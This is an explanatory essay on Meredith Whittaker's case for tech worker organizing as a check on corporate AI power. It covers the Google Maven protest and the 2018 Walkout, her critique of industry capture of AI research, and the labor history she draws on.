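# Meredith Whittaker on tech worker organizing as a check on corporate AI power

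## The Maven campaign and the Google Walkout

Meredith Whittaker is the president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. She argues that tech workers can organize to restrain harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that corporate ethics principles and internal debate do not stop. Her case rests largely on two employee campaigns she helped lead at Google in 2018. The first opposed a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and the second the company's handling of sexual misconduct.

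Whittaker joined Google in 2006. She led product and engineering teams there and founded its Open Research group, according to a biography from the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded with the scholar Kate Crawford to research the social effects of AI. She left Google in 2019, saying the company had retaliated against her for her activism, which Google denied. According to Time, she then advised Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US competition and consumer protection agency), and became president of Signal in 2022.

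A "tech worker", in the broad sense, is anyone whose labor a technology company depends on. Ben Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* sorts these workers into subcontracted service staff, such as janitors, cooks and security guards; subcontracted office staff, whose work ranges from content moderation to software development; and full-time office staff employed directly by the company. The broad sense suits Google, where by Tarnoff's account more than half the workforce was on contract or temporary terms. "Organizing" means building lasting ties among workers so that they can make and enforce demands together, with or without a recognized union. A petition can be part of organizing but is not enough by itself.

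### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up the military's use of machine learning. Military drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so the project's first task was to build software that could identify vehicles and other objects, in as many as 38 categories, and track individuals as they came and went. Google joined that September under an 18-month contract that most of its employees didn't know about.

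A few Google employees found out about Maven early. In a 2024 episode of the 7am podcast, *The woman who spoke out against Google on AI*, Whittaker recalled that someone with access to the small project team messaged her on Signal one night in the fall of 2017. Laura Nolan, a Google engineer in Ireland, learned of the work late that year, when a colleague told her that her team would have to help build air-gapped data centers, which are cut off from outside networks, so that the company could process classified information.

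One organizer, who spoke to Tarnoff under the pseudonym Kim, said a group from the cloud, communications and AI teams first took its concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. Kim said the human resources and ethics compliance departments dismissed those concerns, so the group decided to tell its colleagues. Early in 2018, a post about Maven appeared on Google's internal social network. Kim credits the group with the post, but an article carried by the AI Now Institute says an internal post by the engineer Liz Fong-Jones raised the alarm. Conger and Cameron made the contract public in March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, that the system flagged images for a human to review, and that it was "for non-offensive uses only".

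By then employees were circulating a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. IT-Online (2018) printed the text, which opens by stating that "Google should not be in the business of war". It demands that Google cancel Maven immediately and write, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". The signatories responded to Greene's assurance that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons by saying that the military could easily use it for such purposes once Google had delivered it. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to hire.

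The letter drew about a hundred signatures on its first night and a thousand within a day, by Kim's account. At an all-hands meeting that followed, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid military work asked what voice employees had beyond the question period. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, answered that being able to ask was itself a voice. Many staff found this out of touch, and the meeting helped bring in about a thousand more signatures the next day. Press reports gave a total of just over 3,000 in April and more than 4,000 in June. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), which draws on interviews with 32 current and former employees, puts the final count at nearly 5,000.

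Accounts differ on how much of the campaign was Whittaker's doing. Nolan told the Internet Health Report (2022) that Whittaker "did a bunch of organizing" and wrote the open letter. Nolan herself raised objections inside Google and quit over Maven, so her account is better evidence than the biographical notes of institutions that Whittaker has worked with. Kim writes that the people behind the internal post "helped assemble" the letter, which suggests that several people worked on it. Kim also describes a campaign without a single leader, in which separate groups tracked resignations, fed questions into every all-hands meeting, collected press coverage and made mocking memes, mostly on their own initiative.

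Management responded with more meetings, including three two-hour sessions on Maven that any employee could join. It had assured staff that the contract was a small one-off, but a *Defense One* article on April 12 described Maven as a pilot for further work with the military and tied it to Google's bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth about $10 billion. Kim said that exposing such false assurances damaged management as much as anything else the campaigners did. Greene had told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, but Kim said the company privately expected the figure to reach $250 million a year. That number comes from an anonymous campaigner, but Nolan also believed that JEDI was the executives' goal.

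Support also came from outside Google. The Tech Workers Coalition, which links different kinds of tech workers across companies, started a petition for staff at firms such as Amazon and Microsoft. In May, Peter Asaro and other academics published a letter backing the protesters. About a dozen Google employees had resigned by then. Some later accounts put the number at "dozens", but the news reports closest to the events give the lower figure.

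### Non-renewal and the AI principles

On June 1, 2018, Greene told her division that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The letter had demanded cancellation, which would have stopped the work that month. Non-renewal allowed Google to continue for another nine months and complete the contract. Kim called the decision a huge concession but, in the same interview, urged Google to cancel at once. Whittaker has since said that workers forced Google to "cancel" the contract, although Google only declined to renew it.

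There is less doubt that the protest caused the decision, though Google's leaders gave different accounts. Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*. Pichai said later that year, "We don't run the company by referendum", and that he had listened to people who were building AI. Greene's remark deserves more weight, since she ran the division that held the contract and was speaking to her own employees on the day of the announcement. The two explanations overlap, because some of the earliest objectors worked in Google's AI teams.

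Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. Seven are objectives: AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other six. A second list names four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although where there is a material risk Google may proceed if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh it
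- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- anything built for ends that conflict with international law or human rights

Google added that it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

This only partly met the letter's second demand. The signatories wanted Google to adopt and enforce a policy against any warfare technology. They got a ban on weapons, which Google withdrew in 2025, and a harm test that Google would apply to itself, with no named body to enforce either. The text may not even have ruled out Maven, since software that labels vehicles for a human analyst is arguably not a weapon. Kelleher (2018) criticized the pledge as vague in the headline of *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work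 on Artificial Intelligence*. Nolan objected to the surveillance clause, which was the last straw for her. She said that no treaty sets international norms for surveillance, so powerful states do as they like, and a promise to respect those norms excludes very little.

### The Google Walkout

The networks that employees had built over Maven lasted. In August 2018 *The Intercept* revealed Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China, and a second round of protest and resignations followed. Vicki Tardif, who helped lead the Walkout at Google's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, later described in Unicorn Riot's *Tech Workers Rise Up* how she and others called on the groups that had formed around both projects.

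In late October, the *New York Times* reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, a $90 million exit package despite a sexual misconduct accusation that the company found credible. Rubin said the story contained "numerous inaccuracies" about his employment. In response to the report, a core group of seven employees, including Whittaker, organized a worldwide protest within a week.

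On November 1 workers left their desks at 11:10 a.m. local time, starting with about a hundred in Tokyo. Axios' *Go deeper* (2018) put the turnout at nearly 3,000 in New York and nearly 4,000 at the headquarters in Mountain View, California. About 20,000 people walked out in 50 cities worldwide, equal to roughly a fifth of Google's own employees at the time, or roughly a tenth of its workforce including contractors, some of whom took part.

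In New York, the organizers stood on chairs in a packed park and spoke through a loudspeaker. Whittaker told the crowd that the newspaper's findings were "a small sampling of the thousands of stories we all have" (Refinery29, 2018). She connected harassment with what she called unethical and thoughtless decision-making at the company over the past year, the year of Maven and Dragonfly. Others drew on labor history. The San Francisco protesters met at a plaza named for Harry Bridges, who helped launch the 1934 waterfront strike, and the organizers compared themselves to teachers and fast food workers in a press release.

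The seven had published their demands that day in an essay for *New York* magazine. The first concerned forced arbitration, a term in employment contracts that requires disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Pichai replied to staff a week later with a list of changes, and Google made further concessions in 2019.

| Demand | Google's response by May 2019 |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration in harassment and discrimination cases | Met. Google made it optional for individual sexual harassment and assault claims in November 2018, and ended it for all employment disputes in February 2019 |
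| Let workers bring a colleague or representative to meetings with human resources | Met in part. Google promised that a support person could attend |
| End inequity in pay and opportunity, and open pay data by gender, race and ethnicity to employees and contractors | Not met. Google renewed a diversity goal without promising the data |
| Publish a report on harassment claims, their outcomes and any exit packages | Met in part. Google promised more detail on investigations and outcomes |
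| Create one safe, anonymous process for reporting misconduct, open to contractors | Met in part. Google promised a single reporting site and live support |
| Have the chief diversity officer report to the chief executive and advise the board | No response |
| Put an employee representative on the board of directors | No response |

The organizers were not satisfied with the partial answers. They had argued that human resources could not handle complaints fairly while senior management judged its performance, and Google responded by offering a survey of how employees felt about the department. Stephanie Parker, another organizer, complained in remarks carried by Packt Hub that 20,000 people had asked for a redesign that gave ordinary employees more say, and that management had not even acknowledged the idea as valid. Google did not formally refuse the last two demands, but it had still not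 replied to them six months later, according to Packt Hub's *Google employees lay down actionable demands after staging a sit-in*, and in practice this amounted to a refusal. *Time*'s summary, that Google acceded to employee demands on both Maven and harassment, is therefore too generous.

Some effects may have reached other companies. Participants at the forum where Tardif spoke said recruiters at other companies were now telling candidates that their firms already had the policies Google's workers had campaigned for. These accounts are anecdotal, but they fit Kim's view that action at one company emboldens workers at others.

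### What separated the two campaigns

Both campaigns began over a decision that management had kept from the staff, and in both, the organizers turned to colleagues and the press after concluding that internal channels had failed. Supporters of the Maven campaign opposed a product and wanted a say in what their work was for, but had no complaint about their own pay or treatment. The Walkout, by contrast, challenged working conditions and the distribution of power within the company.

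That difference affected who could join and at what risk. Nearly 5,000 people, around one in twenty employees, signed the Maven letter. The Walkout drew four times as many and included demands on behalf of contractors, who were more likely to lose their jobs if they spoke up. The law also treated the two subjects differently. When Fong-Jones and other employees went to *Wired* about harassment in January 2018, they told colleagues that labor law protected talk about working conditions and that they still considered leaks about Google's products off limits. Maven's opponents had no such clear protection for discussing the project.

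Google made concessions on a single contract and on how it handled individual complaints, but kept the authority to decide which contracts to take and who would judge its managers. The demand for an employee seat on the board directly challenged that authority. An employee director could have raised harassment payouts and military contracts in the same meeting, before newspapers reported on either.

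## Why Whittaker turned from ethics debate to organizing

Before 2018 Whittaker tried to change Google by persuasion, speaking around the world about the harms of AI. In a later interview on Guy Kawasaki's *Remarkable People* podcast, she said that around 2017 she noticed people clapped at the end of her speeches, "but then the decisions don't change". She said the Walkout grew out of that experience.

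When Whittaker left Google in July 2019, she explained in a farewell note to her colleagues why she thought the company's power was dangerous and what workers should do about it. Boing Boing quoted parts of the note.

### The argument

Her reasoning in the note, filled out from her testimony and interviews of the same period, has five steps.

1. AI gives a few companies power that almost nobody outside them can check. Whittaker wrote that Google, by moving into fields such as healthcare, fossil fuels and city government, was gaining "significant and largely unchecked power to impact our world". A month earlier, Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives why so few companies hold this power. The core techniques of AI are decades old, but only a handful of firms have the data and computing power that made them useful,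 and most start-ups rent from those firms.
2. The pursuit of earnings steers that power. "You can't have a company whose ultimate rationale is shareholder value" deciding how to automate weapons, she said in The Nation's *Move Fast and Build Solidarity* (2019).
3. Giving critics a seat at the table creates the appearance of debate without changing the decision. Google held town halls and ran message boards where staff could dissent, and in her view people "conflated having a voice with having power".
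4. Centralized power rarely yields without collective action. "Power doesn't move based on the force of argument", she said in The Irish Times' *‘Short window’ to stop AI taking control of society, warns ex-Google employee* (2019). She added that social movements, and organized workers in particular, have played a central part in structural change throughout history.
5. Tech workers should therefore apply labor organizing to their industry's ethical failures.

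She also warned in the note of "a short window in which to act" before AI became part of the infrastructure and it was too late to add safeguards.

Whittaker was the first author of the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018*, which reviewed the ethics codes that technology companies were adopting and found no strong outside oversight behind them. The public could compare a company's final decision with its principles, but could neither see how the company made that decision nor reverse it. The report's main example was Dragonfly, the censored search engine for China. Google kept developing it after promising not to build technology that violated human rights principles, and never explained how the project was consistent with that promise. The report also cited an experiment in which telling engineers to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their decisions.

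Their evidence for the second step is weaker. They noted that shares in Facebook and Twitter fell sharply but briefly after the companies announced more spending on privacy, security and fighting misinformation. That suggests investors can punish such spending, but two brief drops can't show how executives weigh it.

The fourth step is a broad claim about history, and it may underrate the influence of argument. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) traces how Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police. Researchers showed in 2018 that such systems worked less well on women and people with dark skin, and civil rights groups and Amazon employees then demanded an end to the sales. Amazon suspended them only in June 2020, during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The research alone had not changed the company's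 policy, but under pressure Amazon adopted a remedy that critics had spent years developing.

### How workers exert pressure

Whittaker's theory, as she told The Nation, is that managers will move "when it's more costly to stay where they are". She has said less about how workers can bring that about, and Boag and colleagues supply much of the detail. They classified 150 collective actions from a public archive of tech worker protests and drew on the labor organizer Jane McAlevey, who holds that workers win if they can create a crisis for the employer.

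Whittaker identifies workers' knowledge of what a company is building as a source of pressure. She told Congress that whistleblowers reveal products that would otherwise stay hidden from regulators and even most of the company's staff. Boag and colleagues add that employees' technical expertise makes them credible critics.

Whittaker also names refusal. In conscientious objection, a worker refuses on moral grounds to build or support a particular product or contract. Boag and colleagues give the example of nine influential Google engineers who declined to build the air gap that the company needed to compete for secure government contracts. Reports at the time suggested that the feature was not technically hard, so Google could have assigned it to others. The nine had leverage because the company did not want to alienate or bypass them. Boag and colleagues contrast them with the livestock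 handlers at a pork plant that McAlevey studied, who could stop the production line by refusing to unload the hogs.

Publicity played a large part in the campaigns Whittaker helped lead, and she values it as a way around official channels. Boag and colleagues explain that a company depends on customers, suppliers, the press and the universities that send it interns, and that workers can turn any of them against a project. Publicity is also the easiest tactic to use, but managers can wait out a letter with no threat behind it. Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150 actions in the archive, against 11 protest strikes, and it recorded no strike by a majority of a company's workers.

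The scholars, more than Whittaker, argue that losing scarce staff hurts companies. A service stops when its drivers stop work, but a website keeps running when its engineers stop fixing bugs, and the company suffers later as it falls behind its rivals. Boag and colleagues therefore credit the success of some early open letters partly to companies' fear of losing talent. Whittaker's remark about costs is consistent with this idea, and in September 2019 she acted on it by promoting a list of ten questions from AI Now that students could ask tech companies in job interviews, in a post reproduced by Silicon Republic. This pressure weakens when jobs are hard to find.

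### The four prescriptions

In her farewell note, Whittaker asked Google's workers to do four things, the first of which was to "unionize — in a way that works". She had said after the Walkout, "We are not going to play whack-a-mole with every new outrage". A union would give workers a lasting organization instead of a new campaign for each scandal. US law requires an employer to bargain with a recognized union over pay, hours and working conditions, but it generally leaves the choice of products to management. A conventional union would therefore have had more power over the Walkout's demands than over Project Maven.

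Whittaker did not specify an organizing model, and in 2019 she described the organizers as "in uncharted territory". Tech workers have since tried more than one model. In 2021 employees of the software company Glitch signed what Boag and colleagues describe as the first collective agreement for software engineers. It covered basic labor rights, discriminatory pay and hiring, and accountability for products, but set no wage floors.

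The Alphabet Workers Union, founded the same year at Google's parent company, is also open to contractors, temporary workers and vendors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts*. It had about 700 members and no formal recognition when it took up the case of a suspended data-center contractor. In Tech Policy Press' *The Precarity of Tech’s Shadow Workforce*, the contractor recalled that Google and the staffing firm Modis settled and had to post a notice that workers could discuss pay and join a union. The contractor called this a slap on the wrist for Google but a strong victory for a union of that size. The settlement protected the workers' right to talk to one another but gave them no say over what the data center was for.

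The note's second request was to "protect conscientious objectors and whistleblowers". The AI Now Institute's *Let’s begin with better regulation, protecting workers* (2018) had already called on companies to let workers abstain from a project "without retaliation or retribution". The nine engineers could refuse because they were influential. A formal rule would extend the same choice to junior programmers and contractors, whose managers might otherwise dismiss them. A manager could still give the work to someone else, so the rule would act as a check on the company only if enough workers used it, or if those who did were hard to replace.

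Workers should also "demand to know what you're working on, and how it's used". Whittaker told Congress that even a company's workers often don't know where their technology will end up. With a right to know, Google's staff would have learned of Maven when the company signed the contract, instead of months later through a few colleagues. The other protections depend on the right to know, because nobody can object to a use they haven't heard of. AI Now's 2019 recommendations, excerpted by Explore AI Ethics (2019), paired that right with a right to contest harmful uses. Classified contracts would be the hardest case, since a company can't lawfully describe secret work to everyone who contributes code to it.

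The last request was to "build solidarity with those beyond the company". If only one company's staff refuse a contract, a competitor can take it. Boag and colleagues describe an attempt to prevent this in December 2016, when tech workers pledged not to help build databases that would identify people by religion or national origin. They were responding to Donald Trump's talk of a registry of Muslims. The pledge drew 2,843 signatures, including from staff at Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Before it, Twitter was the only large tech company that had publicly opposed a registry. Facebook, Apple, Google and others then made similar commitments, and each announcement made the next one easier. The administration did not pursue the registry, but that alone doesn't show that the pledge was the reason.

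### Lessons from the mills and the auto plants

Whittaker developed the historical side of her argument with the labor scholar Nantina Vgontzas in *These Machines Won't Kill Fascism*, a 2021 essay in The Nation. The essay begins in Lawrence, Massachusetts, in 1912, when a new state law cut the working week for women and children to 54 hours. The textile mills complied but ran the looms faster, so people worked harder and took home less pay. The workers went on strike with the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, and won higher wages but no control over the machines. The owners then placed spies on the shop floor and sped up the looms again, which cost some workers their jobs and wiped out the raise.

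According to Whittaker and Vgontzas, the auto workers of the 1930s learned from this. In the sit-down strike at Flint, Michigan, in 1936–37, they occupied the "mother plants", factories whose parts the rest of the company could not operate without, and forced the industry to recognize their union. They then challenged managers almost daily over the pace of work through shop stewards, slowdowns and more strikes.

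That control did not last. The union had given no-strike pledges during the Second World War, and during the postwar Red Scare its leaders purged left-wing members and made deals with management. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, argued that labor should seek "a larger pie" instead of a larger slice. Bargaining narrowed to pay and benefits. Whittaker and Vgontzas quote James Boggs, an auto worker and writer, who said that in 1948 the union gave management the sole right to run production. Rapid automation followed, and by the early 1960s, Boggs wrote, workers were doing in eight hours what had taken twelve. The companies also stockpiled parts at every plant, so that a stoppage at one could no longer halt the others the way it had in the Flint strike.

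Whittaker and Vgontzas conclude that an employer can take back what workers win unless the workers also gain control over the technology that governs their work. The Lawrence example supports this well, because the owners used the looms to cancel the raise. The auto industry supports it less clearly, because the postwar bargain brought many auto workers decades of rising wages, pensions and health insurance, gains that the essay largely omits. Control also proved reversible, since the Flint workers won some control over the pace of production and later lost it. They had kept it through their continued ability to stop the plants.

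Whittaker came close to this view in 2019, when she told Silicon Republic that "it's unclear that you'll ever win a fight like that once and for all" and that workers needed enough power to keep pushing back. The history of Google's AI principles is consistent with her account. The company wrote its ban on weapons in 2018 under pressure from its staff and was free to drop it in 2025.

The essay is less definite about what control would mean in a technology company. Its clearest example comes from Amazon warehouse workers in Poland, who demanded a slower pace and access to the data and algorithms that set it. For office staff, Whittaker and Vgontzas mention a right to refuse unethical work and a say in company decisions. AI Now had made a more specific proposal in 2018, to give ordinary employees seats on company boards, which was also one of the Walkout's demands.

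### Unelected engineers and elected governments

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised a democratic objection to this kind of activism in February 2019, when employees were protesting a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. He told CNN that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. If voters choose a government and the government chooses its weapons, it is hard to see why a group of well-paid engineers should be able to overrule them. It is also unclear whether the activists at Google spoke for their colleagues, since most employees never signed the Maven letter.

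Whittaker's remark about shareholder value is a partial reply, since nobody elected Google's executives either, and they answer to investors. This is a good reason to prefer workers to executives, but Nadella was comparing workers with the state. Whittaker and Vgontzas go further in their Nation essay by proposing a coalition between workers who refuse to build a system and the people it would be used on, such as immigrants under surveillance by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports people. The engineers would then be acting with the people harmed, some of whom, like civilians filmed by a military drone abroad, have no vote in the country that runs the system.

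The coalition makes the workers' claim more representative but doesn't give them an electoral mandate. How much the lack of a mandate matters depends on what the workers demand. Whittaker's case is strong for an engineer who refuses to work on a weapon, because the government can still buy it elsewhere, and for a whistleblower who exposes a secret contract, because voters then have more information. Her case is weaker when workers demand, as in the Maven letter, that Google never build any warfare technology, and weaker still if workers across the industry enforce the same ban. Whittaker herself says that only a few companies can build AI at scale, so if all of them refused, the refusal would come close to a veto over public policy.

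Boag and colleagues expect the most powerful groups of workers to use their leverage sparingly, out of a sense of duty. But Whittaker does not accept this kind of voluntary restraint as a safeguard when companies offer it.

Organized workers may also want the contracts that Whittaker opposes. The Nation cites the writer David A. Banks, who pointed out that unionized workers at Boeing and Lockheed Martin are a dependable part of the national-security state. Their jobs depend on military orders. Whether union members use their power against a weapons program depends on their beliefs and allies.

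### Engineers and drivers

In *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power*, Petcoff and Tarnoff favor organizing but say class makes it difficult. They observe that tech workers occupy a "contradictory location" in American society. Many are well paid and identify with management, even though they have bosses and can organize like other workers. An engineer may own company stock and write the software that sets a warehouse worker's pace, so the two workers can want opposite things from the same program.

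Employers also treat coders and drivers differently. In October 2018, weeks before the Walkout, Thom Hoffman, an Uber driver, tried to enter the company's headquarters carrying a petition with about 5,000 signatures, and a security guard slammed Hoffman to the ground. Jeff Ordower, an organizer who was there, said managers tend to see coders as "our people" and drivers as frightening. A later Tech Workers Coalition meeting in San Francisco drew an Uber driver but no Uber engineers, although one organizer there spoke of wanting the two groups to fight together.

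Boag and colleagues' archive also suggests that white-collar and blue-collar workers campaign over different things. About half of the actions labeled white-collar also carried an "ethics" label, compared with fewer than one in eleven of those labeled blue-collar. The labels may exaggerate the gap, because a protest against an algorithm that sets warehouse quotas could be labeled as either ethics or working conditions, while Whittaker treats it as both.

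Whittaker again proposes a coalition, this time with an example that answers the objection more directly. Whittaker and Vgontzas cite Adrienne Williams, an Amazon delivery driver and organizer, who said that employees in Seattle designed dangerous and inefficient routes for drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Williams wanted drivers and engineers to design the routes together. The drivers knew what was wrong with the software and the engineers knew how to change it, and a better route need not leave either group worse off.

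Cooperation is harder when one side has to give something up. In December 2018 Whittaker and the other Walkout organizers demanded that Google end the gap in pay and opportunity between contractors and full-time staff, pointing to its quarterly profit of $9.2 billion. Google had made no significant concession on this when The Nation reported on the campaign in 2019. At Facebook, by contrast, contractors backed by full-time colleagues defeated a plan to fire them if they refused a contract with less vacation and fewer benefits. Supporting the contractors did not require those colleagues to accept lower pay or slower promotion. One Tech Workers Coalition volunteer thought engineers would join lower-paid workers out of self-interest, once they became convinced that companies would eventually treat them like contractors too.

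## Worker power in Whittaker's view of AI governance

Governments rely on independent researchers to tell them what a technology does, and on regulators to set limits on it. Whittaker thinks AI companies have too much influence over both groups, which is a large part of why she wants organized workers to help govern AI. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that a few large companies control the data and computing power behind modern AI, which lets them shape what universities study and what the public learns. "Capture" means that researchers or regulators depend on an industry, and that this dependence biases what they study, say or enforce in its favor.

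### How companies came to shape AI research

Whittaker starts in 2012 with AlexNet, a program that recognized objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Citing her essay, the AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* recounts that it became apparent around then that existing algorithms would improve greatly with more data and computing power. The big tech companies had plenty of both, and they hired the people who knew how to use them. Whittaker concludes that the decade's celebrated advances came mainly from these resources and not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs.

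A university lab that wants to study the same kind of system needs access to computing power. In a later thread on social media, Whittaker wrote that academics can pay the retail price, which none of them can afford, or get cheap access by tying themselves to a company through a job or a joint appointment. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists other ties she described in the essay, including doctoral programs with industry sponsors, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of academic research, to define "fairness".

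Whittaker also distrusts the usual remedy of widening access to AI research. In 2020 a federal commission on AI and national security, whose members included tech executives, called for "democratizing" that access. If the government buys computing time for universities from Amazon or Google, public money goes to those companies and the researchers still depend on them.

*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) collects figures on how close universities and companies have become. The share of new PhDs in AI-related fields at US and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% by 2020. Google researchers co-wrote 167 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2025, seven of the conference's twelve board members had corporate affiliations.

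These figures measure the industry's presence in research, not its effect on what researchers conclude. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) doesn't establish that effect either, because a well-funded paper may attract citations by being good. More direct evidence comes from inside Google. Whittaker's essay cites a December 2020 Reuters report on documents in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. The same month, Timnit Gebru, who had criticized Google's work on large language models, lost her job there. According to Biometric Update, Gebru later said that even while she worked at Google, it had been easier to influence the company's policy through outside pressure.

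Whittaker compares this to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. The military shaped university research and, with its allies, punished dissenting scientists. She cites a 1992 report that the Army had accused a critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program known as Star Wars, of falsifying credentials. She argues that tech companies, facing pressure from regulators, now sideline their critics in much the same way.

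The parallel is good on dependence, since in both cases one rich patron supplied what a whole field needed. It is weaker on punishment, because a company can fire a researcher but lacks the powers of a state. Gebru went on to found a research institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. That money gave the institute independence, but it was far too little to buy the computing power needed to build the largest models.

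Whittaker's advice to academics was similar to her advice to Google's staff. She urged them to talk openly about the bias that industry money introduces and to organize so they could protect one another from the backlash, writing that this was "a battle of power, not simply a contest of ideas".

### What later progress does to the argument

Whittaker's 2021 claim about breakthroughs has held up poorly. It was open to dispute even then, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was only four years old. AI systems have since far surpassed those available in 2021, through new training methods as well as greater scale. She had been more careful in her 2019 testimony to Congress, acknowledging "improvements and innovations" alongside the growth in data and computing power.

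A 2025 blog post with the same title as her essay, *The steep cost of capture*, makes a related objection. It cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. On this view, the discovery that a fairly simple method keeps improving with scale was an important scientific result, and the companies that tested it did more than repackage old algorithms.

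Whittaker's point about concentration holds despite this. If scale works, whoever can pay for it has more power than they would if it didn't. Her point would be in doubt if progress came mostly from cheap ideas that any laboratory could use.

The blog post's other objection is harder to answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral were all newcomers, and they built leading models without decades of private data. The AI Now Institute replies that the main players have hardly changed, because Microsoft backs OpenAI while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. That is a fair point about ownership and cloud computing, but workers who want to threaten to leave are better off with half a dozen companies competing for the same engineers than with a monopoly.

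### Privacy law and labor organizing

In a June 2023 interview with the news site Context, Whittaker concluded that if companies can capture the people who study and regulate them, good rules need support from people the industry does not pay. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, and US agencies had just announced that they would police biased automated systems. Whittaker welcomed the prospect of more oversight but feared that the industry would have too much say in it. In her view, meaningful regulation depends on the people AI is most likely to harm "building power and making demands".

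Whittaker put her hopes in privacy law and labor organizing. A law that limits how much data companies may collect deprives them of data they need to build more powerful models. Once a model exists, organized workers can refuse to accept it on their employer's terms. Her example of organizing was Hollywood, where the Writers Guild of America and the Screen Actors Guild wanted limits on the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

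Both unions went on strike that year and won some contract protections for writers and actors. Their success supports Whittaker's argument, but they were long-established unions that could stop film and television production. They also bargained over how studios use AI and had no say in how OpenAI or Google builds it.

The industry also has some influence over workers. A union is funded by its members' dues, so a company can't cut off its funding as it can a laboratory's, but a tech worker's salary and shares still depend on the company doing well.

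### Babbage and the control of labor

Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed forerunners of the modern computer, also wrote an influential book on running factories. In *Origin Stories*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Logic(s)*, Whittaker argues that both projects aimed to discipline labor.

Whittaker begins her account of Babbage's machines with Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer who had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables after the Revolution. There were too few mathematicians, so de Prony split the work into three levels. A handful of experts wrote the instructions, and at the bottom 60 to 80 clerks did the simplest sums. Many were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers. Babbage designed his first machine, the Difference Engine, to do the clerks' work. The Analytical Engine, which he designed with Ada Lovelace, took its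 punched cards from the Jacquard loom, which standardized weaving patterns and regimented the workers who tended it. One contemporary thought the Analytical Engine could replace de Prony's middle level too.

Babbage explained in his book why employers gain from dividing work this way. Once a job is split into small tasks, the owner can call most of them unskilled and pay less for them. The owner can also measure each task and see who is slow. Whittaker traces these methods of division and record-keeping to plantations, where owners used them to control enslaved people, though she cautions against equating factory labor with slavery.

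This history matters to her view of governance because workers in it are the targets of computing as well as its builders. Warehouse workers are plainly targets, and engineers are becoming targets too. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that employers were pressing programmers to use AI coding tools that undercut their skills.

The historical argument is suggestive but incomplete. Babbage never finished either engine, so neither was used to discipline workers. He sought government money for them by arguing that they would produce better navigational tables, and errors in the existing tables were causing shipwrecks. Whittaker treats the engines' printed output as a way to watch the operator, though she grants that it also helped to find errors. Even if Babbage did want to control labor, an early designer's motives don't determine what computers must do now. The quotas in today's warehouses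 are better evidence for her conclusion.

The essay also contains an argument against Whittaker's own strategy. Babbage held that strikes harm workers because they give employers a reason to invent machines that replace them. Whittaker reports this to show that he understood automation as a weapon against labor, and she does not try to refute it. The argument applies with some force to programmers, whose work AI companies are eager to automate. Her Nation essay with Vgontzas offers a partial reply, since a union that controls how technology enters the workplace can block the replacement as well as bargain over pay.

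### Worker protections as public policy

Whittaker has never proposed that workers should govern AI alone. In her June 2019 testimony to the House science committee, Whittaker described organizing as one of the main ways in which anyone was then holding AI to account, and added that "we need much more". She asked Congress for four things:

- a public assessment of an AI system's likely effects before a government or company buys or uses it
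- an end to claims of trade secrecy that block oversight
- disclosure of the systems, and the vendors, involved in decisions about consumers
- stronger legal protection for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors at technology companies

One of her examples shows why she thought technical fixes would not be enough. Since 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used an algorithm to help decide whether to detain an immigrant or release them on bond. Officials adjusted it several times to restrain overly punitive agents. In 2017 the agency changed it so it could only recommend detention. That year the agency detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, over three times as many as the year before. The new administration was also pursuing a tougher detention policy, so the algorithm can't account for the whole increase. Still, the case supports Whittaker's point that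 making a system fairer achieves little if the people who control it can reverse the change.

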